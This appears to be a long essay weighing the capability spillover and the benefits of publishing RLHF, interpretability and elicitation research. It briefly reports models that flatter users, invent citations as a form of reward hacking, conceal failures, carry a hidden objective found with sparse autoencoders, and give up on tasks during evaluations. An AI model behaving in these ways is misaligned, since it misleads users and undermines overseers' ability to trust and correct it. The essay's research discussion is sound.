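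This spillover mostly made GPT-3 more useful, and there is less evidence that it gave the model new abilities. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, until OpenAI mixed some of GPT-3's original kind of training back in. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to avoid such losses because developers might otherwise choose a more capable model without alignment training. The commercial appeal of RLHF, an inherently dual-use method, was therefore part of the argument for it as a safety technique.

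### How much it sped up AI

Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper, later guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020. He thought this might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the effect was much larger. In early 2023 he put ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success because he saw no other substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

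The estimates differ partly because Christiano's few days are for his own work, while Habryka's $10 billion is for a product that many people built. Their estimates for ChatGPT itself were closer. Habryka put total AI investment at $200–500 billion for the year, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano was happy to accept that. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8–16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment does.

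They disagreed about what OpenAI would have released without RLHF. Christiano thought a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. In his view, ChatGPT became popular because it was easy to use and because most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought they would have noticed by the time GPT-4 came out anyway.

Habryka thought imitation would have given OpenAI much less control, especially over whether the chatbot said something scandalous, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. He called this the likely crux.

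The InstructGPT results give some support to each of them. Raters preferred responses from the RLHF model to those from a model trained by imitation alone by nearly three to one. But a chatbot trained only by imitation might still have amazed people who had never used a chatbot. Average preferences also provide little evidence about rare, scandalous answers, which could matter more to a company deciding whether to release a product.

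Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved badly enough in February 2023 to make the news, and Habryka cited it as an example of what happens without RLHF. The claim relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, and another participant thought Microsoft had just trained it poorly. The chatbot repeated itself a lot, which earlier models without RLHF had not done. The two were arguing about whether a safety method had worked, but neither could look up whether Microsoft had used it.

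They also disagreed about who else would have developed RLHF. Christiano thought somebody was bound to, and named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Habryka did not find this convincing, because Schulman was also motivated by safety. The only other lab he knew had built an RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. He wanted an example from people who hadn't got the idea from Christiano's circle.

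In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues list work on learning from human ratings or rankings going back to 2011, and say their algorithm takes the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014. Their main contribution was to make that approach work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks. Given the earlier work, somebody else would probably have done the same eventually, but we can't tell from this history whether the delay would have been six months or four years.

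### What safety researchers built on it

Ouyang and colleagues describe RLHF as a building block in several proposals for aligning systems more capable than people. In one, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and are trained on a person's verdicts. In another, recursive reward modelling, people train AI assistants, which then help them judge the next system's work. Both proposals need a way to train a model on judgements that are expensive to collect, and RLHF provides one.

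RLHF's failures became research topics too. Some researchers measured how far a developer can push a reward model's score before the answers get worse. Others studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Training on human approval might well encourage sycophancy, but Anthropic found it in large models that hadn't been through RLHF, so RLHF can't be the only cause.

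Most of the best-known early work on these topics came from people who could have learned about RLHF without reading a paper. Researchers at OpenAI proposed debate and did a prominent study of over-optimisation. DeepMind, which had helped to develop RLHF, proposed recursive reward modelling, and Anthropic did much of the early work on sycophancy. People also moved between the three labs. Jan Leike went from DeepMind to OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, who had led the work on debate, went the other way.

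If OpenAI and DeepMind had kept RLHF private in 2017, then, much of this research could probably have happened anyway. Christiano had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with fairly small language models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger, and most of the follow-up work didn't go well even with GPT-3. He considers this the best argument against the value of his early work, because researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and done something else in the meantime.

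Outsiders contributed more to the method itself. In 2023 researchers at Stanford introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) explains that DPO is more accessible because the usual form of RLHF has to load three or four models at once. The Stanford team derived DPO from the same penalised objective that RLHF uses, and probably couldn't have done so if nobody had published that objective. DPO also let everyone else do preference training with less compute, so it had spillover too.

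Other researchers worked on the method's assumptions. The 2017 reward model allows for random mistakes by raters, but not for mistakes that follow a pattern. *B-Pref* (2021), a paper presenting a benchmark for methods that learn from preferences, noted that ignoring such patterns could lead a system to misread what people want.

For some safety questions, outsiders need the models as well as the method. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) examined whether post-training (everything developers do to a model after pretraining, including RLHF) makes models invent more references. This required comparing the same model before and after each stage, which is impossible when a company offers only the finished model. The researchers therefore used Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, whose developers had released a copy from every stage.

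*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) trained open models with reinforcement learning and found that the models' willingness to disclose failures was unstable. The researchers could return to a saved copy of a model and continue training with only the later random choices changed, which a customer of a commercial chatbot can't do either. OpenAI had published a full description of RLHF in 2022, but knowing how it works would not have been enough for either team.

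### How long outsiders took to recover the details

In 2020 OpenAI used RLHF to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and found that larger models did better. Huang and colleagues describe their March 2024 paper as the first open reproduction of that pattern. Their paper came about three and a half years later, even though OpenAI had released its data, some code and one trained model.

Huang and colleagues list more than 20 details that they had to get right, and some look trivial. For example, programs add filler to short examples to make them all the same length. If the same symbol marks both filler and the end of an answer, the model may never learn to stop writing. Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, makes the drift penalty unreliable. The 2020 paper also contained a small error in the formula for setting up the reward model, and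 they found the correct formula in OpenAI's code.

They chose summaries because InstructGPT was too hard to reproduce. Training took a long time, and nobody can quickly judge whether one 800-line program is better than another. *OpenRLHF* (2024), published two months later, describes a free software package for RLHF and lists eleven tricks for keeping training stable.

Three and a half years is probably longer than outsiders needed. Few groups may have tried at first, and good open models to train were scarce. Huang and colleagues used the Pythia models, which came out only in 2023. Anthropic had its own RLHF system working by 2022, so a well-funded company with experienced staff needed much less time.

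A complete open recipe took nearly as long. In November 2024, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) released the data, code and training recipe for a set of models based on Meta's Llama 3.1. Most of the team worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. Their 70-billion-parameter model averaged 76.2 across their tests, compared with 75.3 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 69.6 for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. It scored 88.3 on safety, between GPT-4o mini's 84.9 and Haiku's 91.8.

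Tülu 3 came 32 months after InstructGPT, but only about a month after the version of Haiku it was tested against. Outsiders can match a commercial model's scores without working out its methods. Lambert and colleagues combined what companies had disclosed with academic research and a new technique of their own, so their recipe may be quite different from Anthropic's. Haiku and GPT-4o mini were also their makers' cheaper models.

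Companies reproduced each other's work faster. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining the training in detail. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well, and published its algorithm. The method was reinforcement learning, applied mostly to questions with checkable answers, so it is related to RLHF but not the same.

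DeepSeek left things out too. *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, And other SoTA* (2025) lists R1's training data, fine-tuning code and RLHF details among the missing parts. In March 2025 a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong published *DAPO* (2025), an open system for this kind of training. According to *VAPO* (2025), the *DAPO* team identified problems that earlier work hadn't disclosed and proposed four techniques to fix them. One problem was entropy collapse, in which a model settles too early on a narrow range of answers. By May enough groups had tried to reproduce R1 to prompt a survey of their work, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

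| Earlier work | Open counterpart | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summarisation models, September 2020 | Huang and colleagues, March 2024 | 42 months |
| InstructGPT, March 2022 | Lambert and colleagues, November 2024 | 32 months |
| OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | *DAPO*, March 2025 | 2 months |

The later gaps are much shorter, but that doesn't show that everyone got faster. ByteDance and DeepSeek are companies with a lot of computing power, while the slower projects involved academics and nonprofits. Both companies also chose to publish. If they hadn't, competitors might have caught up just as quickly, but everyone else would have learned nothing from their work.

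Similar recipes also don't prove that laboratories discovered them independently. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the published recipes for DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 as the same basic sequence of imitation to establish the form of an answer, then reinforcement learning to improve judgement. The similarity might mean that any competent laboratory would arrive at this sequence, but Qwen3 came out three months after R1, so its developers may have borrowed from R1's published recipe.

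In September 2026, developers were still leaving a lot out of their reports. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) complain in *Rufus-Air* that reports disclose least about the details another team would need. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) makes a similar complaint about models whose weights anyone can download but whose training recipes are missing or incomplete.

Chang and colleagues, who worked at Amazon, post-trained the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model, in eight stages, the last of which was RLHF. Their version scored higher than the developer's post-trained version on every test they reported except creative writing. RLHF raised their creative-writing score from 38.6 to 53.0, but the developer's version scored 60.3, so they may not have recovered everything the developer knew about training on preferences.

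Their success also depended on what others had released. They used 17 public datasets, several of which contained answers from other companies' open models. The imitation stage ran on 512 high-end processors. Chang and colleagues consider the project small enough for teams outside the largest laboratories, but most university groups couldn't afford it.

### What publication did for censors

Some people think published alignment research has helped censors. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that the alignment community has been building a toolkit for them without meaning to. The method that teaches a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions can also teach it to refuse questions about a massacre. A developer can choose raters who share a government's opinions, or collect comparisons that favour those opinions, and RLHF will train the model to favour them too. Some newer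 methods replace the raters with written principles, which are even easier to change.

This is dual use in the way that nuclear technology is, not capabilities spillover, since a censored model needn't be any more capable.

Ball and Hackemann's best evidence on post-training comes from China. Its internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are safe, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of these prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann also describe how Elon Musk had his company's model, Grok, changed to fit his political views, although this apparently involved changing its standing instructions rather than retraining it.

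Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published an early warning about their own model, InstructGPT. When told to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3 because it was better at following instructions. They also wrote that they had aligned it to their contractors' preferences and their own, not to human values in general.

It is less clear that secrecy would have helped. Ball and Hackemann worry most about governments and the companies that train large models. Both have the money and staff to develop such methods themselves, and they are the least likely to wait years for an academic replication. A government can also ban foreign models, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge. The Chinese rules show that censors want models trained to refuse, but they don't show that censors would have lacked the means if OpenAI had published nothing.

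Secrecy would also make censorship harder to detect. Ball and Hackemann want developers to disclose their alignment policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors, and they want better public tests for political bias and missing information. They don't want alignment research to stop. So anyone who accepts their argument has a reason to want more published about how companies train their models.

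### Companies would have lost months, outsiders years

An earlier invented example split the loss from withholding a method between competitors, who adopt it three months late, and outsiders, whose follow-on research is delayed 24 months. The actual delays look similar. DeepSeek took four months to match o1, and a complete open recipe appeared 32 months after InstructGPT. If adoption and outside research are each worth two units a month, as in that example, the total loss is 2 × 4 + 2 × 32 = 72 units, of which outsiders bear 64.

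The weights are still invented, and neither delay measures quite the right thing. DeepSeek could use the product it was copying, which must have helped. Lambert and colleagues started from a published description of RLHF, so outsiders might have waited longer than 32 months if OpenAI had never released one. But the gap between four months and 32 is so large that only large errors could reverse the conclusion. RLHF supports the view that commercially valuable research loses little from secrecy where rival companies are concerned, but it supports the opposite view for outside researchers.

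The loss from withholding also depends on when it happens. In 2017 few outsiders could have done much with RLHF, and the laboratories best placed to use it already had it. By 2024 outsiders had good open models to train and wanted to know why commercial models made things up or flattered their users. Companies had also become more secretive. Lambert and colleagues noted in November 2024 that none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, had released its post-training data. As the method became more valuable, both the likelihood of withholding and the loss it would cause seem to have risen.

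A company could reduce the loss without publishing its latest training methods by releasing copies of a model it no longer sells, saved before and after each stage of training. The fake-citation study needed such copies, and models of 8 to 70 billion parameters that were about two years old were enough. Competitors would probably learn little new from such a release, but outsiders could test how the company's training had changed the model.

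## Interpretability: how often it has improved models, and what secrecy would cost

RLHF makes a model more useful whenever it works, but an explanation of a model's behaviour improves a model only when somebody finds a use for it. We therefore have to check case by case whether interpretability research has improved models.

The best-documented cases all concern attention, the mechanism that lets a language model use information from earlier tokens. Each layer of a model contains many attention heads. A head compares the current token with the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and passes on information mainly from those with the highest weights. Long texts require a lot of computation, because doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons.

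### Induction heads and H3

An induction head continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If a story mentions "Mrs Okafor" and the model later reads "Mrs" again, the head finds what followed "Mrs" last time and makes "Okafor" more likely. Anthropic researchers studying models for safety reasons argued in 2022 that these heads account for most of a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt.

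Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used this research to find out why a cheaper architecture was bad at language. A state space model doesn't look back at earlier tokens. It keeps a running summary, called the state, and updates it at each step:

*x*ᵢ = *A* *x*ᵢ₋₁ + *B* *u*ᵢ

*y*ᵢ = *C* *x*ᵢ + *D* *u*ᵢ

Here *u*ᵢ is the input at step *i*, *x*ᵢ is the state and *y*ᵢ is the output. Training determines the values of *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*. The state stays the same size however long the text is, so these models take little compute to run. But they predicted text less well than Transformers, the attention-based architecture behind most language models.

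Fu and colleagues tested small models on two artificial tasks. In the induction-head task, a model must recall which token followed a special marker. In associative recall, it is given pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by "a" again, and must output "2". The figures are percentages of correct answers. S4D and Gated State Spaces are older state space models.

| Model | Induction-head task | Associative recall |
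|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

They concluded that the older models lacked two abilities: remembering a token that follows a particular event, and comparing tokens across the text. They designed H3, short for "Hungry Hungry Hippos", to supply both:

output = *Q* ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(*K*) ⊙ *V*)

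*Q*, *K* and *V* are three transformed copies of the input, and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The shift part stores the last few tokens, so when the model reaches "2", the inner multiplication can pass the "2" on if the token before it was "a". The diagonal part keeps the "2" for the rest of the text. When "a" appears again, the outer multiplication outputs the "2".

The design also helped with real text. Among models with about 125 million parameters, H3 reached a perplexity (lower is better) of 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a Transformer and 24.0 for Gated State Spaces. A hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest reached 19.6, beating the Transformer. Fu and colleagues trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters, and the 1.3-billion-parameter version generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar Transformer.

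Interpretability deserves only part of the credit. A hybrid of Gated State Spaces and two attention layers scored 19.8, so H3's design improved the score by only 0.2 points once attention could handle recall. The older models also had the fixed-size state that made generation fast. And associative recall came from a 2016 paper on memory in neural networks, so Fu and colleagues could have found much of the problem without knowing about induction heads.

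### What became of H3

Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead developers, later helped create Mamba, a more successful state space model. *Mamba* (2023) again used the induction-head task as a test. A two-layer Mamba model trained on sequences of 256 tokens still solved the task on sequences of about a million tokens.

Mamba's main new idea was selectivity, which lets each input influence what the state keeps and drops. On another test, where a model must copy some tokens and ignore others, putting the selective layer inside H3's design raised accuracy from 57.0% to 99.7%. Swapping H3's surrounding design for Mamba's then changed accuracy by only 0.1 points. The induction-head research's lasting contribution was mostly its test.

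Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling*, credit selectivity with closing much of the gap between state space models and attention. They say state space models are still worse than attention at exact retrieval and associative recall, the weakness Fu and colleagues had set out to fix.

By 2026 many developers were combining the two approaches. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classified 27 model releases from that year and counted 17 as hybrids of some kind. None of the six releases it classified from 2022 and 2023 were hybrids. The paper also listed eleven of the strongest open-weight models in September 2026. Five of them mix attention with layers that carry a fixed-size state: three of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash. All eleven keep some way of looking up individual earlier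 tokens.

*Mamba-3* (2026) reports gains over earlier state space models, both alone and in hybrids with attention.

Designs related to H3 have reached leading models, but their connection to induction heads is loose. The fixed-state layers in those five models also draw on linear attention, a separate line of research, and several rounds of improvement separate them from H3. It is hard to argue that Qwen3.8 would look different today if Anthropic had kept its 2022 findings private.

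### Attention sinks

A head's weights have to add up to one. If *s*ᵢ is the score a head gives to token *i*, the weight on that token is:

weight = e^(*s*ᵢ) / (e^(*s*₁) + e^(*s*₂) + … + e^(*s*ₙ))

An attention head has to put its attention weight somewhere, even when no token is useful. It often puts the weight on the first few tokens of the text, regardless of their content. These tokens are called attention sinks.

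Researchers at MIT, Meta and elsewhere showed in 2023 why sinks matter for long inputs. A chatbot can save memory by keeping only the most recent tokens, but when they tried this with Llama 2, its predictions collapsed as soon as the first tokens were dropped. Keeping the first four tokens as well as the recent ones fixed the problem, and models could then run stably over millions of tokens. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks worked almost as well, so their meaning hardly mattered. The model still can't recall anything from the text it has dropped.

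Later models give the surplus weight somewhere else to go. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which it released in 2025, add a learned number *b* to the formula:

weight = e^(*s*ᵢ) / (e^*b* + e^(*s*₁) + e^(*s*₂) + … + e^(*s*ₙ))

Suppose a text has three tokens that all score 0. The ordinary formula gives each a third of the weight. If *b* is 3, the three tokens together get about 13%, so they can contribute little to the head's output.

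Another solution is a gate, which can turn down a head's output when the head has little to add. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a gate to a small hybrid model, partly to reduce attention sinks. The model's score for finding a fact hidden in a text longer than the model's normal limit rose from 56.4 to 60.9, though some of the gain may have come from the gate's extra parameters. Two of the Qwen3.8 models and Kimi K3 also have gated attention layers.

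Research on attention sinks has probably improved leading models more directly than research on induction heads. But most attention-sink researchers wanted cheaper or better models, so a restriction on alignment research wouldn't have covered their work.

### Choosing which attention heads to keep

*HydraHead* also describes an unusually direct use of interpretability in designing a model. Its developers, at Alibaba, wanted to replace three quarters of the attention heads in a 1.7-billion-parameter model with cheaper ones that carry a fixed-size state. They had to decide which heads the model could spare, and used a technique called activation patching:

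1. They gave the model a text containing a fact it had to find, and then a nearly identical text with a different answer.
2. They ran the first text again, but replaced one head's output with the output it had produced on the second text.
3. They measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell.

A large fall meant the model needed the head, so they kept it. An earlier version of the design simply converted the first three quarters of the heads in every layer. The table compares the two versions. Scores are percentages, and "longer texts" have 64,000 to 256,000 tokens.

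| Test | Fixed split | Heads chosen by patching |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, one key, up to 32,000 tokens | 85.6 | 98.7 |
| Retrieval, one key, longer texts | 62.6 | 81.7 |
| Retrieval, several keys, up to 32,000 tokens | 27.4 | 38.4 |
| Retrieval, several keys, longer texts | 13.7 | 25.9 |
| Hard reasoning | 28.7 | 31.7 |
| Easy reasoning | 62.6 | 62.7 |

The gains in retrieval are large, but a fixed split is an easy baseline to beat because it is made without regard to what the heads do. The developers also chose the heads using short versions of the same retrieval tasks, so retrieval scores were the most likely to rise. Scores on easy reasoning tasks hardly changed. Developers can also choose heads without explaining them, as an earlier method called DuoAttention does. It learns a setting for each head by measuring how much the model's output changes when the head can attend only to the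 sinks and recent tokens.

*HydraHead* was performance research, but it borrowed from safety research. It cites Anthropic's early work on attention heads and a Redwood Research study that traced how 26 heads in a small model worked together to complete a sentence with the right name. It also cites a 2019 academic study, unrelated to alignment, which found that many heads could be removed from a translation model with little loss of quality.

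There is less evidence that interpretability helps developers choose better training data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) says that knowing how a model processes particular examples "may inform" that choice, but it reports no gain over ordinary ways of choosing data.

### The dispute over the record

H3 set off an argument about whether to publish interpretability research at all. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, an online essay that drew a long discussion, called H3 a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. The essay said that H3 would probably not speed up AI much and that its type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. It still argued that spillover was a strong reason not to publish most good interpretability research, though it acknowledged that secrecy would have major drawbacks.

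One reply said that earlier papers had also credited interpretability with advances in capability, but that none of those advances had lasted in leading models. It cited the Bitter Lesson, the observation that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford denies that the lesson applies. He points to the schemes that encode each token's position in the text. Researchers studied how the early schemes failed and designed better ones, which helped make today's very long inputs possible. Using more computing power with the early schemes wouldn't have been enough.

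Potts lists more successes partly because he defines interpretability broadly. He counts informal analysis by people who were just trying to make a model work, and his examples go back to an image classifier from 2013. Under a broader definition, interpretability has more spillover, but a smaller share of it comes from research that anyone would restrict on alignment grounds.

A record of small effects doesn't rule out a large one later. Suppose 300 interpretability papers have come out and none has had a large effect on capabilities. By a standard statistical rule, the true share of papers with a large effect could still be as high as about 3 in 300, or 1%. If one such paper would bring powerful AI forward by three months, the average paper could bring it forward by up to 0.9 days. That is a lot for a single paper, since Christiano guessed that several years of his own work brought it forward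 by only a few days. But 0.9 days is an upper limit based on invented numbers, and the true average might be close to zero.

The public record may also miss some successes. A laboratory that used interpretability to make training much cheaper would have a good reason to keep that secret.

Another commenter thought interpretability research was harmful overall, because improving capabilities is easier than alignment, more people work on capabilities, and more papers use interpretability for capabilities than for alignment. Somebody objected that this didn't follow, because one more way to improve a model may add little when there are already many, while a workable approach to alignment could be very valuable because there are so few.

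I find the objection right in principle, but interpretability would have to produce such an approach.

 

Potts, who is optimistic about interpretability, said in 2025 that he could not yet point to a safety success. Sharkey and colleagues likewise say that the field has produced few tools that make leading systems safer in practice. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its post-training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to look inside the model.

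The commenter who thought the field was harmful wanted researchers to focus on how models represent values, so that their findings would be useful only for alignment. The reply was that research aimed at known problems is less likely to reveal problems nobody has thought of. Such research would also have missed induction heads, which Anthropic found by studying how Transformers work in general.

### Sparse autoencoders and the 2025 reassessments

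Sparse autoencoders were supposed to solve the problem of superposition by separating a model's overlapping concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary. In a common version, training makes this quantity small:

loss = (size of *x* − *x̂*)² + *λ* × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

Here *x* is the original activity, *x̂* is the copy rebuilt from the dictionary, and each *f* measures how strongly one item is active. The first part penalises inaccurate copies, and the second penalises using too many items. A larger *λ* gives a simpler description but a worse copy. Researchers hoped each item would match a concept a person could name, such as flattery or a security flaw in code.

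A group of mostly independent researchers and a team at Anthropic published promising results with this method within weeks of each other in autumn 2023. Both groups had read the same published work on superposition, so their discoveries were not entirely independent. Many others then took up the method. In 2024 Google DeepMind released hundreds of sparse autoencoders it had trained on its open Gemma 2 models.

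In early 2025 several groups compared the method with simpler alternatives.

- Stanford researchers built a benchmark called AxBench, which tests how well different methods can detect a concept inside a model or make the model talk about it. Simply asking in the prompt was the best way to get a model to talk about something, and sparse autoencoders did worse than simple methods at both jobs.
- A group at MIT, with colleagues at Google DeepMind, trained classifiers on 113 datasets under difficult conditions, such as very few examples or wrong labels. Sparse autoencoders gave no consistent advantage over ordinary methods.
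- Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe worked better than probes that used sparse autoencoders, especially on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The team announced that it would give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.
- Another group applied the method to models with random weights, which had learned nothing. An automated test of how easily people could understand the dictionary items gave scores similar to those for trained models.

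Anthropic's researchers kept using sparse autoencoders after these results to look for problems they couldn't name in advance. In a 2025 experiment, the autoencoders helped some teams find a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model. If a researcher already knows which concept to look for, a simpler probe is often enough. Sharkey and colleagues, who include researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, still called sparse autoencoders promising, but said they had trouble scaling to larger models and rested on doubtful assumptions.

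Researchers had made similar corrections before. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model, were popular until researchers showed in 2018 that some kinds looked much the same after the model's weights were randomised. In 2022 researchers traced where a language model seemed to store facts and used the result to edit them. A later paper found that the tracing was almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit.

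### Whether private circulation would have found the same faults

Google DeepMind would probably have discovered the problem with its own probes even if nobody had published on sparse autoencoders. It had the models, the staff and a practical task to try them on. It could then have changed its priorities without telling anyone, and other laboratories would have had to discover the problem themselves.

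Stanford's contribution, AxBench, seems less likely under secrecy. It relied on the sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind had released. Its developers, who included Potts, also worked on rival methods, so they had good reason to include strong alternatives in the comparison. People who have spent two years on a method are less likely to do this. Sharkey and colleagues report complaints that interpretability researchers graded their tools "on their own curve" and left out comparisons with other approaches.

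A closed network like the one Soares proposed could have run the same tests if it had admitted people who doubted the method, but its members would have had to agree to let them in.

Secrecy might also have meant that the mistake wasted less effort. Many outsiders worked on sparse autoencoders only because the early papers were so impressive. If 100 researchers spend a year on a weak method before somebody publishes a correction, they lose 100 person-years. If only ten people inside one laboratory had worked on the method, and they had taken three years to notice the problem, they would have lost 30.

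I don't think this rescues secrecy.

 

The outsiders' time wasn't all wasted, since some of them built the tests that exposed the problem. But if a laboratory relies on a faulty method to decide that a model has no hidden objective, trusting that method for two more years could do far more harm than wasting 70 person-years of research.

### Where spillover and outside checking matter most

The studies of attention had the most spillover, while sparse autoencoders, saliency maps and fact tracing seem to have gained most from outside checks. When a company uses an explanation to redesign a model, the new model's scores show whether the redesign worked. Fu and colleagues could tell without outside checks that H3 could recall tokens. But if somebody labels an item in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary "deception", the label can be wrong for years without making any product worse.

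So if only outside checking mattered, the interpretability research with the most spillover would lose least from secrecy. But other researchers also build on published work, and the studies of attention were very useful for that. The work on induction heads gave the field one of its first detailed accounts of how a language model does something useful, and researchers looking for other mechanisms could use it as an example. If Anthropic had kept it private, safety researchers would probably have lost more than developers of state space models, who would still have had associative recall to test their designs on.

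Laboratories may have other reasons to withhold negative results. A paper showing that sparse autoencoders detect harmful prompts less well than a simple probe gives competitors almost nothing they could use to build a stronger model, so a rule based on spillover would let a laboratory publish it. The laboratory might still withhold the paper if it had promoted sparse autoencoders or told regulators it was using them. Sharkey and colleagues warn that companies "publish selectively" and often have financial conflicts of interest. They also report that lobbyists against AI regulation cited progress in interpretability to claim that the black-box problem had been solved. Publishing negative results makes such claims easier to refute.

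## Elicitation: what outside evaluators lose when methods stay private

A model may fail a test because it can't do the task or because the testers tested it badly. A low score on a test of dangerous ability is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one, because someone with better tools or more patience may get the model to do the task after release.

Small mistakes in testing can make a model look much less able than it is. In a 2024 interview, Filan's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, Barnes, a co-founder of METR, gave the example of testing a chat model with a different conversation format from the one it was trained on. She also described models that gave up on tasks they could do, or stopped to ask for help when there was no user.

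A technique that keeps a model working on a long task usually improves both the evaluator's estimate of the model's capabilities and the product, so most elicitation is inherently dual-use in Steiner's sense.

### The main methods and their gains

Evaluators can change the prompt, for instance by adding solved examples or asking the model to reason before it answers. They can give the model tools, such as a calculator or a web browser, or fine-tune it on examples of the task. With repeated sampling, the model produces many answers and a vote or a second model chooses among them. Evaluators can also use a harness that splits a task into parts and keeps notes between steps.

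It is hard to compare the gains, because ten extra points on a mathematics test may mean more or less than ten on a general-knowledge quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted gains into the amount of training compute that would have had the same effect:

1. Measure how well a model trained with compute *C* does without the technique.
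2. Measure how well it does with the technique.
3. Estimate *C*′, the compute needed to train a model that does equally well without it.

compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

For example, Toolformer is a fairly small model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, it beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train. Its gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to a more than 20-fold increase in training compute. This is a lower bound because a model without tools might have needed to be larger than GPT-3 to match it.

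| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on a language test | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Toolformer | More than 20 on several tests | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Web browser | More than 13 on answering questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
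| Second model picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Harness that runs the model as an agent | More than 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |

Davidson and colleagues took these results from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single figure. The gains also apply only to particular kinds of task. They estimate that training GPT-3 to follow instructions improved its performance at that task more than a 3,900-fold increase in compute would have, but produced no gain on many other language tests.

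The table also covers only models from 2023 or earlier. Developers now train many models to reason step by step, so asking a current model to do so would probably improve its performance less. In a 2025 call for research proposals, the funder Open Philanthropy said researchers still didn't understand how such techniques would affect performance.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Some recent gains from changing the harness have been very large. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions. A model receives each screen as text, chooses an action, and has to work out the rules and the goal as it plays. People can solve all the games, and the score compares how many actions the model needed with how many people needed.

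In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official harness. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew beyond 175,000 characters.

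OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old material instead of dropping it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

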